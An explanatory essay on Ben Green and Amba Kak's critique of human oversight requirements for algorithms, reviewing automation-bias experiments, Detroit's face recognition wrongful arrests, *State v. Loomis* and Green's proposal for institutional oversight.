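# Ben Green and Amba Kak on the False Comfort of Human Oversight of AI

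## What did Green and Kak argue, and what were they answering?

Human oversight of AI means that a person reviews a particular decision or output of an automated system and can accept, change or stop it. For example, a caseworker might read a fraud score before cutting off someone's benefits, or a detective might compare a face recognition match with the suspect's photograph before making an arrest. This is usually called having a "human in the loop". Governments have written it into data protection laws, court rulings and AI regulations, largely on the theory that the person will catch the machine's mistakes.

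Green and Kak (2021) attacked that theory in *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm*, an op-ed published in the online magazine Slate on 15 June 2021. In a notice that day, the AI Now Institute (2021), the research group where Kak worked, described the op-ed as a challenge to "the global convergence toward policies requiring human oversight of AI".

Ben Green came to the subject after several years of experiments on how people use risk assessments, which are scores that predict an event, such as a defendant's rearrest, to inform an official's decision. He has a Harvard doctorate in applied mathematics. In an interview with Hendrix (2022), *Critical Perspectives on Ethics in Technology*, he said he held two posts at the University of Michigan, a postdoctoral fellowship in its Society of Fellows and an assistant professorship in public policy. Amba Kak ran AI Now's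 global policy programme in 2021. She had previously been a policy adviser at Mozilla and a legal adviser to India's telecommunications regulator, according to her AI Now Institute profile, *Amba Kak*. She later advised the US Federal Trade Commission on AI and is now AI Now's co-executive director.

The op-ed was prompted by the European Commission's draft AI Act, published in April 2021. According to a summary from the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), a central part of the draft was a requirement that people oversee "high-risk" systems. The Commission's list of high-risk uses included hiring software, credit scoring, face recognition and systems that help decide who gets public benefits. Article 14 required developers to build such systems so that a person could monitor them in use and prevent or reduce harm.

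### The circle

Green and Kak begin by noting that the Commission was far from alone, as human oversight was becoming a staple of AI policy around the world. They then contrast this policy with the usual reason for adopting an AI system, which is that it will do better than people. An agency buys the system on the promise that it is more accurate or less biased than the staff, and the oversight rule then requires the same staff to notice when it goes wrong. The op-ed's subtitle summarizes the conflict by saying that people must oversee algorithms that were adopted to make up for people's own deficiencies. If the promise is true, the staff seem poorly suited to the job, but if they can reliably correct the system, it is unclear why the agency bought it.

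Green and Kak say this circular reasoning gives false comfort, because a person's name on the decision makes a system look safer than it is. They also say it distracts from uses of AI that are harmful in themselves. A reviewer who checks outputs one at a time has no chance to question whether the system should exist.

Most policymakers would reply that oversight has to be "meaningful", their term for human review that is more than a formality. Green and Kak anticipated this reply. They warn policymakers and companies against "presenting human involvement—even 'meaningful' human involvement—as an antidote to algorithmic harms", a sentence that the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre with ties to Green, quoted in its notice of the op-ed. They want policymakers and companies to engage with the limits of oversight. This is a weaker claim than saying oversight is useless, and easier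 to defend.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that an algorithm and a caseworker each judge the same 1,000 applications, yes or no, and every application has a right answer. The algorithm gets 800 right, the caseworker gets 700, and they disagree on 300. In each disagreement exactly one of them is right, so the algorithm must be right in 200 and the caseworker in 100. Now let the caseworker review the algorithm's decisions. If she overrides it every time she disagrees, she makes two new mistakes for each one she fixes, and the number of right decisions falls to 700, the same as if she had worked alone. If she never overrides it, the number stays at 800 and her review changes nothing. In another 100 cases both of them are wrong in the same way, so comparing their answers can't reveal the mistake.

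So oversight could still help. If the caseworker could identify the 100 disagreements in which she is right, the pair would get 900 right, more than either would alone. To do that, she needs some basis for choosing, most obviously information that the algorithm lacks. For example, an applicant might mention on the phone that her employer went bankrupt last week, which no database shows yet.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, accepts that a person can oversee a narrow tool, because she only has to decide whether its output makes sense in a wider context that she knows about. But the paper calls human-in-the-loop review "conceptually incoherent" for many of the tasks that people now propose to give general-purpose AI. In those tasks, the system takes over the analysis itself. To find out what a machine-written summary of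 a case file has left out, an officer has to read the file, so the summary saves no time. This seems right for summaries, but less obviously right for work where checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

Another way out of the circle is to deny that human oversight is only for catching mistakes. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) set out a range of roles that a regulator might want a person to play. The person might be there to slow a process down, to give reasons to whoever the decision affects, or because people deserve to deal with a human being when the stakes are high. The circle doesn't undermine any of these roles. But the article also describes the mistake that Green and Kak identify, calling it the "MABA-MABA trap" after the old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Regulators fall into the trap when they assume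 that a person plus a machine will have the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues reply that the combination is a new system, with problems that neither part had alone. The European draft also justified oversight mainly as a way of preventing or reducing risk, so the op-ed's argument does apply to it.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers had met these problems long before AI policy existed. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", a short article about industrial plants and aircraft flight decks. Green's later paper on oversight draws on it.

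Bainbridge observed that designers of automated plants tend to see human operators as unreliable and try to eliminate them. But operators are still left with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, and they must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. This is in some ways harder than their old job. Operators who no longer run the plant by hand lose skill, yet they only have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual. They also lack a running sense of what the plant has been doing for the last hour. Laboratory studies had found that even a motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens.

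In her article, she even described the same circular problem. If a computer makes the decisions because human judgement isn't good enough for them, she asked, whose decision should stand when the two differ? She wrote that the "human monitor has been given an impossible task." She wanted designers to give operators better displays and regular practice, and didn't conclude that plants should do without them. She suspected that the most reliable systems, where people hardly ever step in, would need the most spending on training.

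A control room is only loosely comparable to a welfare office. A caseworker sees a steady stream of decisions rather than waiting through hours of nothing, so the half-hour limit has little bearing on her work. On the other hand, a plant failure usually shows up on a dial eventually, while a wrongly denied benefit may never be noticed. A judge who jails a defendant because of a high risk score will never find out whether the defendant would have stayed out of trouble. In both places, people do seem to defer to an automated system and check less carefully because of it, a tendency that later researchers called automation bias.

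Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's point about fading skill to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They argue that long use of AI wears down the abilities an overseer needs, while current agents are designed in a way that gives the overseer almost nothing to work with. Interfaces display a reminder to "double-check" the output but offer no further guidance. They propose a remedy close to Bainbridge's, which is to build the tools and working routines around the overseer's needs and take steps to maintain the overseer's skill.

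### Forty-one policies

The op-ed is short, and Green gave much of the detail behind its argument later, in a paper he wrote alone, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green 2021). He collected 41 policy documents that call for human oversight and sorted them by what they ask for. He first posted the paper on 10 September 2021, three months after the op-ed, and thanked Kak in it. *Computer Law & Security Review* published it in 2022. The paper covers only algorithms that governments use, a narrower scope than the op-ed's, but it goes further by proposing a replacement, institutional oversight, under which an agency must justify an algorithm with evidence and win public approval before using it. The writer Cory Doctorow retold the paper on his blog Pluralistic, where he described "we'll put a human in the loop" as the "cure-all response" to any objection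 to using an imperfect AI where the stakes are high.

Twenty of the 41 documents restrict solely automated decisions, meaning decisions in which no person takes part. The best-known rule of this kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, but even then the person can demand that a human step in and can contest the result. Because the rule covers only "solely" automated decisions, an agency could, on a literal reading, escape it by having an employee click "approve" at the end, whether or not the employee has looked at anything.

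Fourteen documents emphasize human discretion, meaning that an algorithm may advise an official but the official still decides. The Wisconsin Supreme Court took this position in *State v. Loomis* in 2016. Eric Loomis argued that a judge had violated his right to due process by sentencing him to six years in prison after seeing his score from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment whose maker kept its workings secret. The court rejected his argument, holding that judges may consider such a score as long as it doesn't determine the sentence. It also ordered that reports containing a score carry written warnings, including one that studies had raised questions about whether these tools overstate the risk posed by minority offenders. A rule like this lets judges depart from the score but never obliges them to, and a judge who followed every score while calling it just one factor among several would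 be hard to detect.

The remaining seven documents call for meaningful human input. They are the most demanding because they start by acknowledging that a person's presence can be an empty gesture. Washington State's 2020 law on face recognition, for example, requires "meaningful human review" when a public agency uses the technology for decisions with serious consequences, such as access to housing or health care. The law defines this as review by people who have training and the authority to change the decision. Microsoft had backed the bill. Green, citing work by the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, told Hendrix that it was much less strict than many civil rights groups had wanted. This suggests why a company might prefer a law of this kind to a ban, though it doesn't show that the review clause is worthless.

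The requirements for "meaningful" oversight have grown since then. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, discusses a September 2026 report in which the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights held that merely having a human in the loop is not enough. The committee wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that the system's output hasn't already shaped. Crick, who is chief scientific adviser at a British government department, adds that reviewers need permission to act on that view and the practical power to do so in the time available. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the phrase "human in the loop" itself. They think it hides what the person does in a particular decision, and they compare its use to greenwashing, in which a company makes its environmental record look better than it is.

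None of this has deterred legislators. By August 2026, the United States alone had enough human-in-the-loop legislation for Khan (2026) to write an overview of it from labour's perspective, *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*. Green's criticism of the 41 older documents would also apply to any new law that assumes, without testing, that people can provide the oversight.

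## Can people catch an algorithm's mistakes?

Green and Kak's argument depends on the factual claim that people can't reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong. A test of this claim has to count both the errors a reviewer catches and the correct answers she reverses.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a system gets 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases right and a reviewer checks all 1,000. She corrects half of the 200 errors but also wrongly reverses 15% of the 800 correct answers. She has fixed 100 cases and spoiled 120, so 780 end up right, 20 fewer than without her review.

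The general condition is easy to derive. Let a be the share of cases the system gets right, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of its correct answers that she spoils. After her review, the share of right answers is

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

This is higher than a only if (1 − a)c is greater than as, which is the same as

c/s > a/(1 − a)

For a system that is right 80% of the time, the right-hand side is 4, so the reviewer has to correct errors at more than four times the rate at which she spoils correct answers. In the example, she corrects them at only 3.3 times that rate. The right-hand side rises to 19 for a system that is right 95% of the time and to 99 for one that is right 99% of the time, so a more accurate system needs a more discerning reviewer. Someone who overrides at random (c = s) will make any system that is right more than half the time less accurate.

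This condition treats all mistakes as equally bad. If missing an abused child is far worse than making a needless home visit, it may be worth adding several needless visits to catch one child the system missed. The condition also compares the reviewed system only with the unreviewed one. When a system might fail, it makes sense to compare the result with the person working alone too, since a reviewer can improve on a failing system and still do worse than if she had never seen its output.

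### Green and Chen's experiments

Some of the evidence behind Green's view came from experiments he ran with the computer scientist Yiling Chen. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) built a risk assessment from the records of 47,141 American defendants whom courts had released before trial. They recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to be rearrested or fail to appear in court. A randomly chosen 304 participants also saw the algorithm's estimates.

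Green and Chen knew what had happened to each defendant, so they could score participants' predictions. An estimate p scored 1 − (p − o)², where o is 1 if the defendant was rearrested or missed court and 0 otherwise. Participants without the algorithm averaged 0.756, barely above the 0.75 they would have scored by answering "50%" every time. Seeing the algorithm's estimate raised the average to 0.786, but participants would have done better by copying it, since the algorithm alone scored 0.807.

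Of the participants who saw the algorithm's estimates, 23.7% beat it and 64.1% did worse. Luck probably explains some of the wins, since 25 cases is a small sample, and Green and Chen found no strategy that reliably outperformed the algorithm. The more confident participants were in their own work, the worse they did. Their ratings of the algorithm's accuracy were not significantly related to how accurate it had been on the cases they saw.

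The participants were laypeople, and judges might do better. Participants also had almost no outside information with which to catch a mistake, because the profiles contained only the five facts that the algorithm used, plus race and gender. The experiment is good evidence that people can't improve a prediction by looking at the same data, but weaker evidence about a judge who has a defendant and two lawyers in front of her.

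### The three ingredients

In his later paper, Green found that policies calling for "meaningful" oversight usually require the reviewer to have the power to override the system, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information for herself. He argued that the evidence was against all three requirements.

American judges often override risk assessments. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consult one before deciding on pretrial release. The tool recommended releasing 90% of defendants immediately without bail money, but according to research that Green and Chen cite, the share whom judges actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then drifted back down. Judges in Virginia and in Cook County, Illinois, also overrode many recommendations for release. Green calls such overrides detrimental. They kept people in jail whom the tools recommended releasing, and he cites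 several studies in which judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. One analysis of Kentucky found no effect on racial disparities, while another found that they grew.

These figures don't fully support the word "detrimental." A judge who detained someone may have had reasons the score didn't account for. The Kentucky numbers show that overrides can defeat the purpose of a tool adopted to reduce detention, but not how many of the overrides were mistakes. Green and Chen's experiment is more informative because the researchers could check the answers. Participants departed from the algorithm's estimate in 59% of cases and on average made it less accurate. They raised the estimate for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white ones.

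Several policies call for explanations of an algorithm's output, but Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. In one, trust rose even though the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked. In another, showing people how a model worked made them worse at detecting and correcting its errors. People seem to take an explanation partly as a sign that the algorithm is competent, which is a problem if the explanation is meant to help them find its mistakes.

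The main obstacle to independent judgement is automation bias. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into omission errors, where people fail to act because the system raised no alarm, and commission errors, where they follow bad advice despite evidence against it. Police in London made commission errors when they used live face recognition. Green reports Fussey and Murray's finding that officers judged the system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate, although nothing obliged them to accept a match. He also cites a review which found that automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to check the system.

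Seeing a score may change how much weight even a conscientious reviewer gives to each consideration. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, risk assessments led judges, law students and laypeople to give more weight to risk relative to other factors. Chen described a similar shift in *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a talk on her work with Green at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Participants who saw risk scores became more averse to risk, so the scores changed what they were trying to achieve as well as what they believed about the defendant.

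*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) partly explains why London police trusted their system too much while American judges ignored theirs. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where someone could in principle know the answer, such as whether two photographs show the same man. In forecasts of what people will do, they have more often found "algorithm aversion", a tendency to disregard a tool after seeing it make mistakes. Neither tendency helps much with oversight, which requires people to depart from the system in the right cases.

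### Allegheny County

The same paper contains the best evidence that people sometimes do pick the right cases. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare screeners a tool that searched county records and produced a risk score from 1 to 20. Screeners take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether someone should investigate. When the tool rated a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, a screener needed a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

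The county later discovered that a glitch had made some database queries return zeros instead of real information about the family, so screeners had seen scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores screeners saw with the ones the tool should have shown. No ethics board would have approved an experiment that gave false scores to people deciding whether a child was in danger.

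The screeners hadn't been ignoring the tool. They sent 58% of the calls that deserved its highest-risk label for investigation before the tool arrived, and 71% afterwards. But they didn't always follow it. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, and only about 30% of the rest. The decisions of the social workers who then visited the families provide some outside confirmation. In that band, the social workers accepted for services more than half of the families whose scores were too low, and 15% of the others.

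Screeners were worse at catching scores that were too high. Outside the highest band, they investigated these calls about as often as calls with correct scores. They were less likely to investigate calls that got the highest-risk label only because of the glitch, but still investigated 57% of them, compared with 66% of all calls with that label.

Green gives this study half a sentence and contrasts it with another in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse. The study deserves more attention, mainly because it suggests when oversight can work. The screeners had heard the call, which the tool had not processed, and they could look up the correct information in the county's records. They had also learned to do the job without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired after the tool's arrival would do as well. Separate information helps meet the condition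 above because it lets a reviewer correct more errors without also changing more right answers to wrong ones.

The study is less informative about mistakes that a tool makes when it is working properly. De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as wrong when it differed from the tool's own corrected score, and the differences were often small. It is easier to notice that a family's history is missing from a database than to notice that a model's score is wrong about what that history means for a child.

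### Doctors and teachers

Newer experiments have tested professionals, which answers one of the main objections to the early work. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. They told the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They then lowered its accuracy in stages, from 90% in the first ten cases to 60% in the next ten, 50% in the ten after that, and zero in the last ten.

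When the AI was 90% accurate, the physicians using it got 81% right, which was worse than the AI alone. As the AI's accuracy fell, they caught some of its errors and were more accurate than it in each of the later stages, but their own accuracy also fell, to 58% in the last stage. Half of the physicians had classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer, and this unaided accuracy stayed roughly level. In all three later stages, physicians did worse with the AI than they had without it. Schlicker and colleagues point to a 2024 meta-analysis of human–AI combinations by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone for comparison, both on people worsening a good system's results and on a bad system worsening people's.

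Only six of the 48 said afterwards that they had noticed the AI getting less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed. The physicians' confidence in their own diagnoses fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% made the physicians doubt themselves instead of the AI.

The trial only loosely resembled hospital work. Eighteen of the participants were final-year medical students, nobody could examine a patient, and AI systems rarely fail by suddenly getting every answer wrong. In the last stage, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture from a different recording, as an extra clue that the system was broken, so they can't say how much of the final drop came from the AI's wrong answers. Still, the physicians listened to the evidence themselves, which makes this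 a fairer test of expertise than asking laypeople to predict rearrests.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) made the mistake much easier to see. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work marked 5 out of 10, with a list stating which of its five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8, and others saw work with only one, so the fair mark was 2. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI had. Megalokonomou said in Monash University's *AI blind spot* that they wanted to test the standard reassurance, "don't worry, a human will check the AI's work."

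When the 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.39 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.59 points for those who thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference. The label's effect on harsh marks seemed larger among younger teachers and those more comfortable with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain.

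Most of the problem is not specific to AI, although the headline result is about AI. Teachers left nearly half of a three-point error in place even when they believed a colleague had made it, and even though the page in effect gave them the right answer. People anchor on the first mark they see, and the AI label made this somewhat worse in one direction. Replacing the algorithm with a junior colleague would not have fixed it. However, this was a single exercise in an online survey with no consequences for a real student, and teachers might take more care over a real report card.

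### Attempts to make reviewers better

The most intuitive remedy is to have reviewers make up their own minds before they see the AI's answer. Green and Chen tested this and several other ways of presenting a score in a second set of experiments, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). They asked 1,156 participants to predict defendants' behaviour and 732 to predict whether borrowers would repay loans. In both settings, participants predicted most accurately when they decided first. Green listed this approach among the promising directions for research in his later paper.

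But in the heart-sound trial, physicians who had to decide before seeing the AI's answer did no better overall than those who saw it from the start. In the last stage, they got 52% right, compared with 65% for the other group. The AI was wrong every time in that stage, so whenever a physician switched to its answer, she gave up a correct one.

These results may be compatible. In Green and Chen's experiments the algorithm was better than the participants, so anything that helped them combine its estimate with their own would raise their scores. Recognizing bad advice is a different skill, and Green and Chen found that it didn't improve under any of their conditions. Participants didn't rely on the algorithm more when it was accurate and less when it wasn't. Deciding first might help people use a good system without protecting them from a broken one, though nobody seems to have tested this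 directly.

Feedback has not helped much either. Green and Chen told one group what had happened after each prediction, and this group did no better than people who had never seen a score. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a predicted probability was right, since a defendant with a 20% risk of rearrest will sometimes be rearrested. Physicians had clearer feedback in the two experiments of *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), where an AI wrongly classified some patients as especially sensitive to a treatment. The patients' recoveries showed that the treatment worked equally well for everyone or, in the second experiment, for no one. Most of the physicians stuck with the AI's classification anyway.

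A simple warning may help somewhat. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports an experiment in which 93% of participants given information about the AI's errors said they had noticed some, compared with 82% of those who weren't given it. But the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong. A warning could also make people distrust correct answers, so that they introduce more errors as well as correcting more.

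Schlicker and colleagues suggest moving part of the job away from the individual reviewer. A doctor who sees one patient at a time, under time pressure, would have trouble noticing that a system has started missing heart murmurs. The hospital and the developer can track the system's results across thousands of patients, where such a change would be much easier to see.

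## Does a human reviewer shift the blame and excuse systems that should not be used?

In his paper, Green argues that policies requiring human oversight would do harm even if reviewers learned to follow an algorithm when it was right and override it when it was wrong. The policies would make it easier for an agency to adopt a system that it shouldn't use at all, and would shift responsibility for the results from the people who chose the system to the employee who operates it.

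Even an excellent reviewer can only correct wrong outputs. Critics of predictive policing and face recognition also object to surveillance and unequal treatment, which would continue or get worse if the tools became more accurate. Green thinks better oversight would help agencies defend these tools against critics who argue they should not be used at all. He and Kak had touched on this in the op-ed.

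One of Green's examples is Austria's public employment service, which had an algorithm to help decide what support to offer job seekers. According to Green, the agency praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but when the public raised concerns, it called the algorithm only a "second opinion" that a person would review. Both descriptions could be true of a tool that does well on average but badly for some people. Still, they let the agency take credit for the tool's successes and blame the reviewer for its failures.

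The Austrian case shows how officials defend a system, but not whether they would have dropped it if they couldn't promise human review. Detroit comes closer to showing that. Vice (2020) reported that in 2019 the city debated police use of face recognition in public and chose to regulate it instead of banning it. The new policy required police analysts to verify each match and get a supervisor's approval. Human checks were part of the compromise that kept the technology in use, though a ban might have failed even without them.

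### The moral crumple zone

In "Moral Crumple Zones", a 2019 article that Green cites, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared human operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology's reputation, even if the operator had little control over what happened. The lack of control matters because an operator who skips an easy check is partly at fault, whoever designed the system.

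Green's main example involves both. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his young daughters over the theft of watches from a shop in 2018, and held him for thirty hours. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented him, describes the events in *Williams v. City of Detroit*. Police sent a blurry still from the shop's video to the Michigan State Police, whose software returned Williams's expired driving licence as a possible match. Detroit police then put his photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him out. The contractor hadn't been in the shop and had only seen the same video. When a detective applied for a warrant, he left out the facts that would have shown the magistrate how weak this evidence was.

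The match was weak even by the software's ranking. CBS News (2021) found that Williams had come ninth among 243 candidates, and that a state police analyst had forwarded his photo only as a lead. An analyst, a detective, a contractor and a magistrate were all involved between the match and the arrest, and none of them stopped it. The contractor's choice was not independent evidence, since the software had selected Williams's photo for its resemblance to the man in the video.

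Williams says a detective who questioned him guessed that "the computer got it wrong." The department's leaders blamed the detective instead. As ClickOnDetroit reported in *'Shoddy investigative work'* (2020), police chief James Craig apologized and used that phrase. A year later he told CBS News that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed." The department disciplined the detective and removed a commanding officer from his post. Green adds that representatives of the three companies behind the technology had also blamed the investigators.

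Green accepts that the investigation was poor, but considers the chief and the vendors more responsible. They had introduced a technology known to be less accurate on Black faces to the US city with the largest share of Black residents, where many people had opposed it. He also writes that the chief admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Craig told a public meeting that the software would misidentify people 96% of the time if officers used it "by itself", which department policy forbade. A manager at DataWorks Plus, the company that supplied it, told Vice that a search returns hundreds of candidates, not one. A list of 243 photos has at least 242 wrong people in it, so Craig's estimate isn't an error rate in the usual sense. But the need to choose from such a list also weakens his defence, because if the software can't identify anyone without a person's judgement, the department's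 choice of who makes that judgement, and with what training, is part of how the technology works. The ACLU says that Detroit had no face recognition policy at the time and hadn't trained its officers in the risks. The DataWorks manager said that his company doesn't tell customers how to use its product.

Because there was no policy in Williams's case, Porcha Woodruff's arrest is a better example of what oversight policies do. By February 2023, Detroit's rules had said for more than three years that a match was only a lead and could never be the sole basis for an arrest. That month, police arrested Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after the software produced her photo and the victim picked it from a line-up. The line-up pick may have seemed to satisfy the rule, because the match was no longer the only evidence. Craig's successor as police chief, James White, told reporters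 that investigative lapses were to blame and not the software, according to Michigan Public (2023). The rule helped White treat the arrest as a failure by individual officers.

Courts may reinforce this pattern. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November of that year a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to sue the detective he accuses of relying solely on a face recognition match to identify him as a cheque fraudster. According to the complaint, the police department's policy allowed matches only as leads. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that an officer in Reno, Nevada, "took full responsibility" in January 2026 for arresting a man on an uncorroborated match, while the man's lawyers blamed the department's practices more broadly.

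It seems fair to hold such officers partly responsible. Osorio got the charges dropped by showing that he hadn't been at the bank, and a detective can check that without understanding an algorithm. Green would not make operators completely immune, but he would reduce their share of the blame if the agency shouldn't have been using the algorithm or couldn't reasonably expect people to oversee it.

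Blaming the operator also doesn't always protect the institution. Williams sued the detective, the city and the chief of police, and in June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules. But this took more than four years, and he could sue over the technology only because he knew police had used it. Clare Garvie, a lawyer at Georgetown University who studies police face recognition, told CBS News that the accused almost never find out it was used.

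### Detroit's new rules

According to the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024), Detroit police may not hold a line-up based on a face recognition match alone, or seek an arrest warrant based only on a match and a line-up identification. Before seeking a warrant, a detective must document independent evidence and get two supervisors to sign off. The department must also train its officers and audit every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to get a warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

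The police department's use of face recognition then fell from about 100 searches in 2023 to 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet. Only one of the nine produced a lead. The department credits the stricter rules for the drop, but it has no figures on how many arrests or convictions face recognition has led to. It says it has finished the audit, but it couldn't immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary of the findings. Fewer searches should mean fewer false matches, though these numbers don't show whether wrongful arrests have fallen. A woman alleged another false match in a 2025 lawsuit, but police told Michigan Public (2025) that a number plate had led them to her and that they hadn't used face recognition.

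The supervisors' signatures are a familiar form of human oversight, and tired supervisors can sign forms without reading them. The ban on warrants that rest on a match and a line-up doesn't depend on anyone noticing that the software is wrong, because it applies even when everyone involved believes the match. That rule is closer to what Green wants than to the policies he criticizes, although he would ban police face recognition altogether. Williams welcomed the new safeguards but also said he would prefer the police "not use it at all", according to Insurance Journal's *Detroit Agrees to $300K Settlement in Wrongful Shoplifting Accusation Case* (2024).

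### Can a score inform a sentence without deciding it?

Green finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin ruling that a risk score may inform a sentence but not determine it. The court praised risk assessments for promoting better outcomes, yet it upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the trial judge "would have imposed the same sentence" without the score. Scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so judges have no reason to use a score if they may do so only when it changes nothing.

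An invented example shows how the court's rule could make sense. A judge sentences 100 people and is torn between prison and probation in ten cases. She looks at every score, but the scores tip her decision only in those ten. They have then informed all 100 decisions and changed ten, but no score was enough on its own to decide a case. Judges treat other evidence, such as a letter from an employer, the same way.

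The ten defendants would have reason to object, though, because for them the score made the difference between prison and probation. Perhaps the court only meant that Loomis had no grounds for complaint because the score hadn't affected him, much as appeal courts disregard a harmless error. On that reading, the ruling isn't contradictory, but it doesn't settle what the ten are owed.

The rule also depends on a judge knowing how much a score has influenced her. Green thinks this is unlikely, since people in experiments unknowingly gave more weight to risk after seeing a score. A judge might sincerely say that she would have passed the same sentence without the score, and be wrong. The written warnings that the court ordered are little help, because knowing that scores can be biased in general doesn't show her whether the one in front of her is too high.

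Green thinks the court should have kept the scores out of sentencing until their quality improved, or for good if it wasn't comfortable with an algorithm altering a sentence. He likewise thinks an agency should fix or stop using any system that needs frequent overrides. That seems too strict for a tool that works well but lacks information only a person can get, like the one in Allegheny County. He goes on to propose a more flexible alternative.

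### Institutional oversight

The agency must publish its justification, and the process applies only to high-stakes decisions. Green would begin with "red lines", uses that no amount of accuracy or review could make acceptable. His examples are face recognition and predictive policing. In the law review article *Beyond the Iudex Threshold*, Brown (2024) also proposes banning some high-risk machine judgements, but keeps human oversight as an essential supplement that serves as "the machine's conscience".

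If no ban applies, the agency asks how much the decision depends on discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A decision needs discretion when officials have to balance vague or conflicting goals in cases that are hard to classify in advance. A trustworthy algorithm is one that has done well in rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness on the task in question, and whose code, training data and development are open to inspection. The standard rises with the stakes. Green combines the two considerations in a table:

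| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, alone or mainly. The algorithm helps only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit. | People decide alone. |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, alone or mainly. | People decide, alone or mainly. The algorithm helps only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit. |

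COMPAS, the tool in *Loomis*, seems to belong in the top right. Sentencing requires a lot of discretion and the tool is secret, so judges would decide without it. Green warns that too much human involvement could make decisions in the bottom left worse. The usual arrangement, in which an algorithm advises and a person decides, is not the default in any cell, so an agency that wants to use it has to produce evidence that it works.

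Agreeing on where a decision belongs is hard. Green cites the view that there is no objective answer to how much discretion officials should have. Someone who sees judges' discretion mainly as a source of bias would put sentencing further to the left, and the table can't show they are wrong.

The evidence would come from trials of reviewers and algorithm together. Developers would first watch laypeople use the algorithm in a lab, which is quick and cheap, and then test the practitioners who would use it at work. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. Green writes that none of the existing policies required such a trial before an agency adopted a system. A trial could show that staff make a good system worse, but it would probably miss a fault that appears later, like the database glitch in Allegheny County, so the agency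 would still need the monitoring.

All this takes time and money. Suppose a tool would spare 20 people a month a needless stay in jail. If trials and hearings delay its use by 18 months, 360 people will be jailed needlessly in that time. If the tool would instead jail an extra 20 people a month, the same delay spares 360 people. Whether the process is worthwhile depends on how often such tools are harmful, which agencies can't know without testing some of them. Small counties would struggle to run experiments. They could use results from elsewhere, but Green cites research showing that how staff respond to an algorithm depends on local details.

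The last step is public approval. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could publish their plans and respond to public comments, as they already do when they make regulations. He concedes that getting the public to participate meaningfully is still an open problem.

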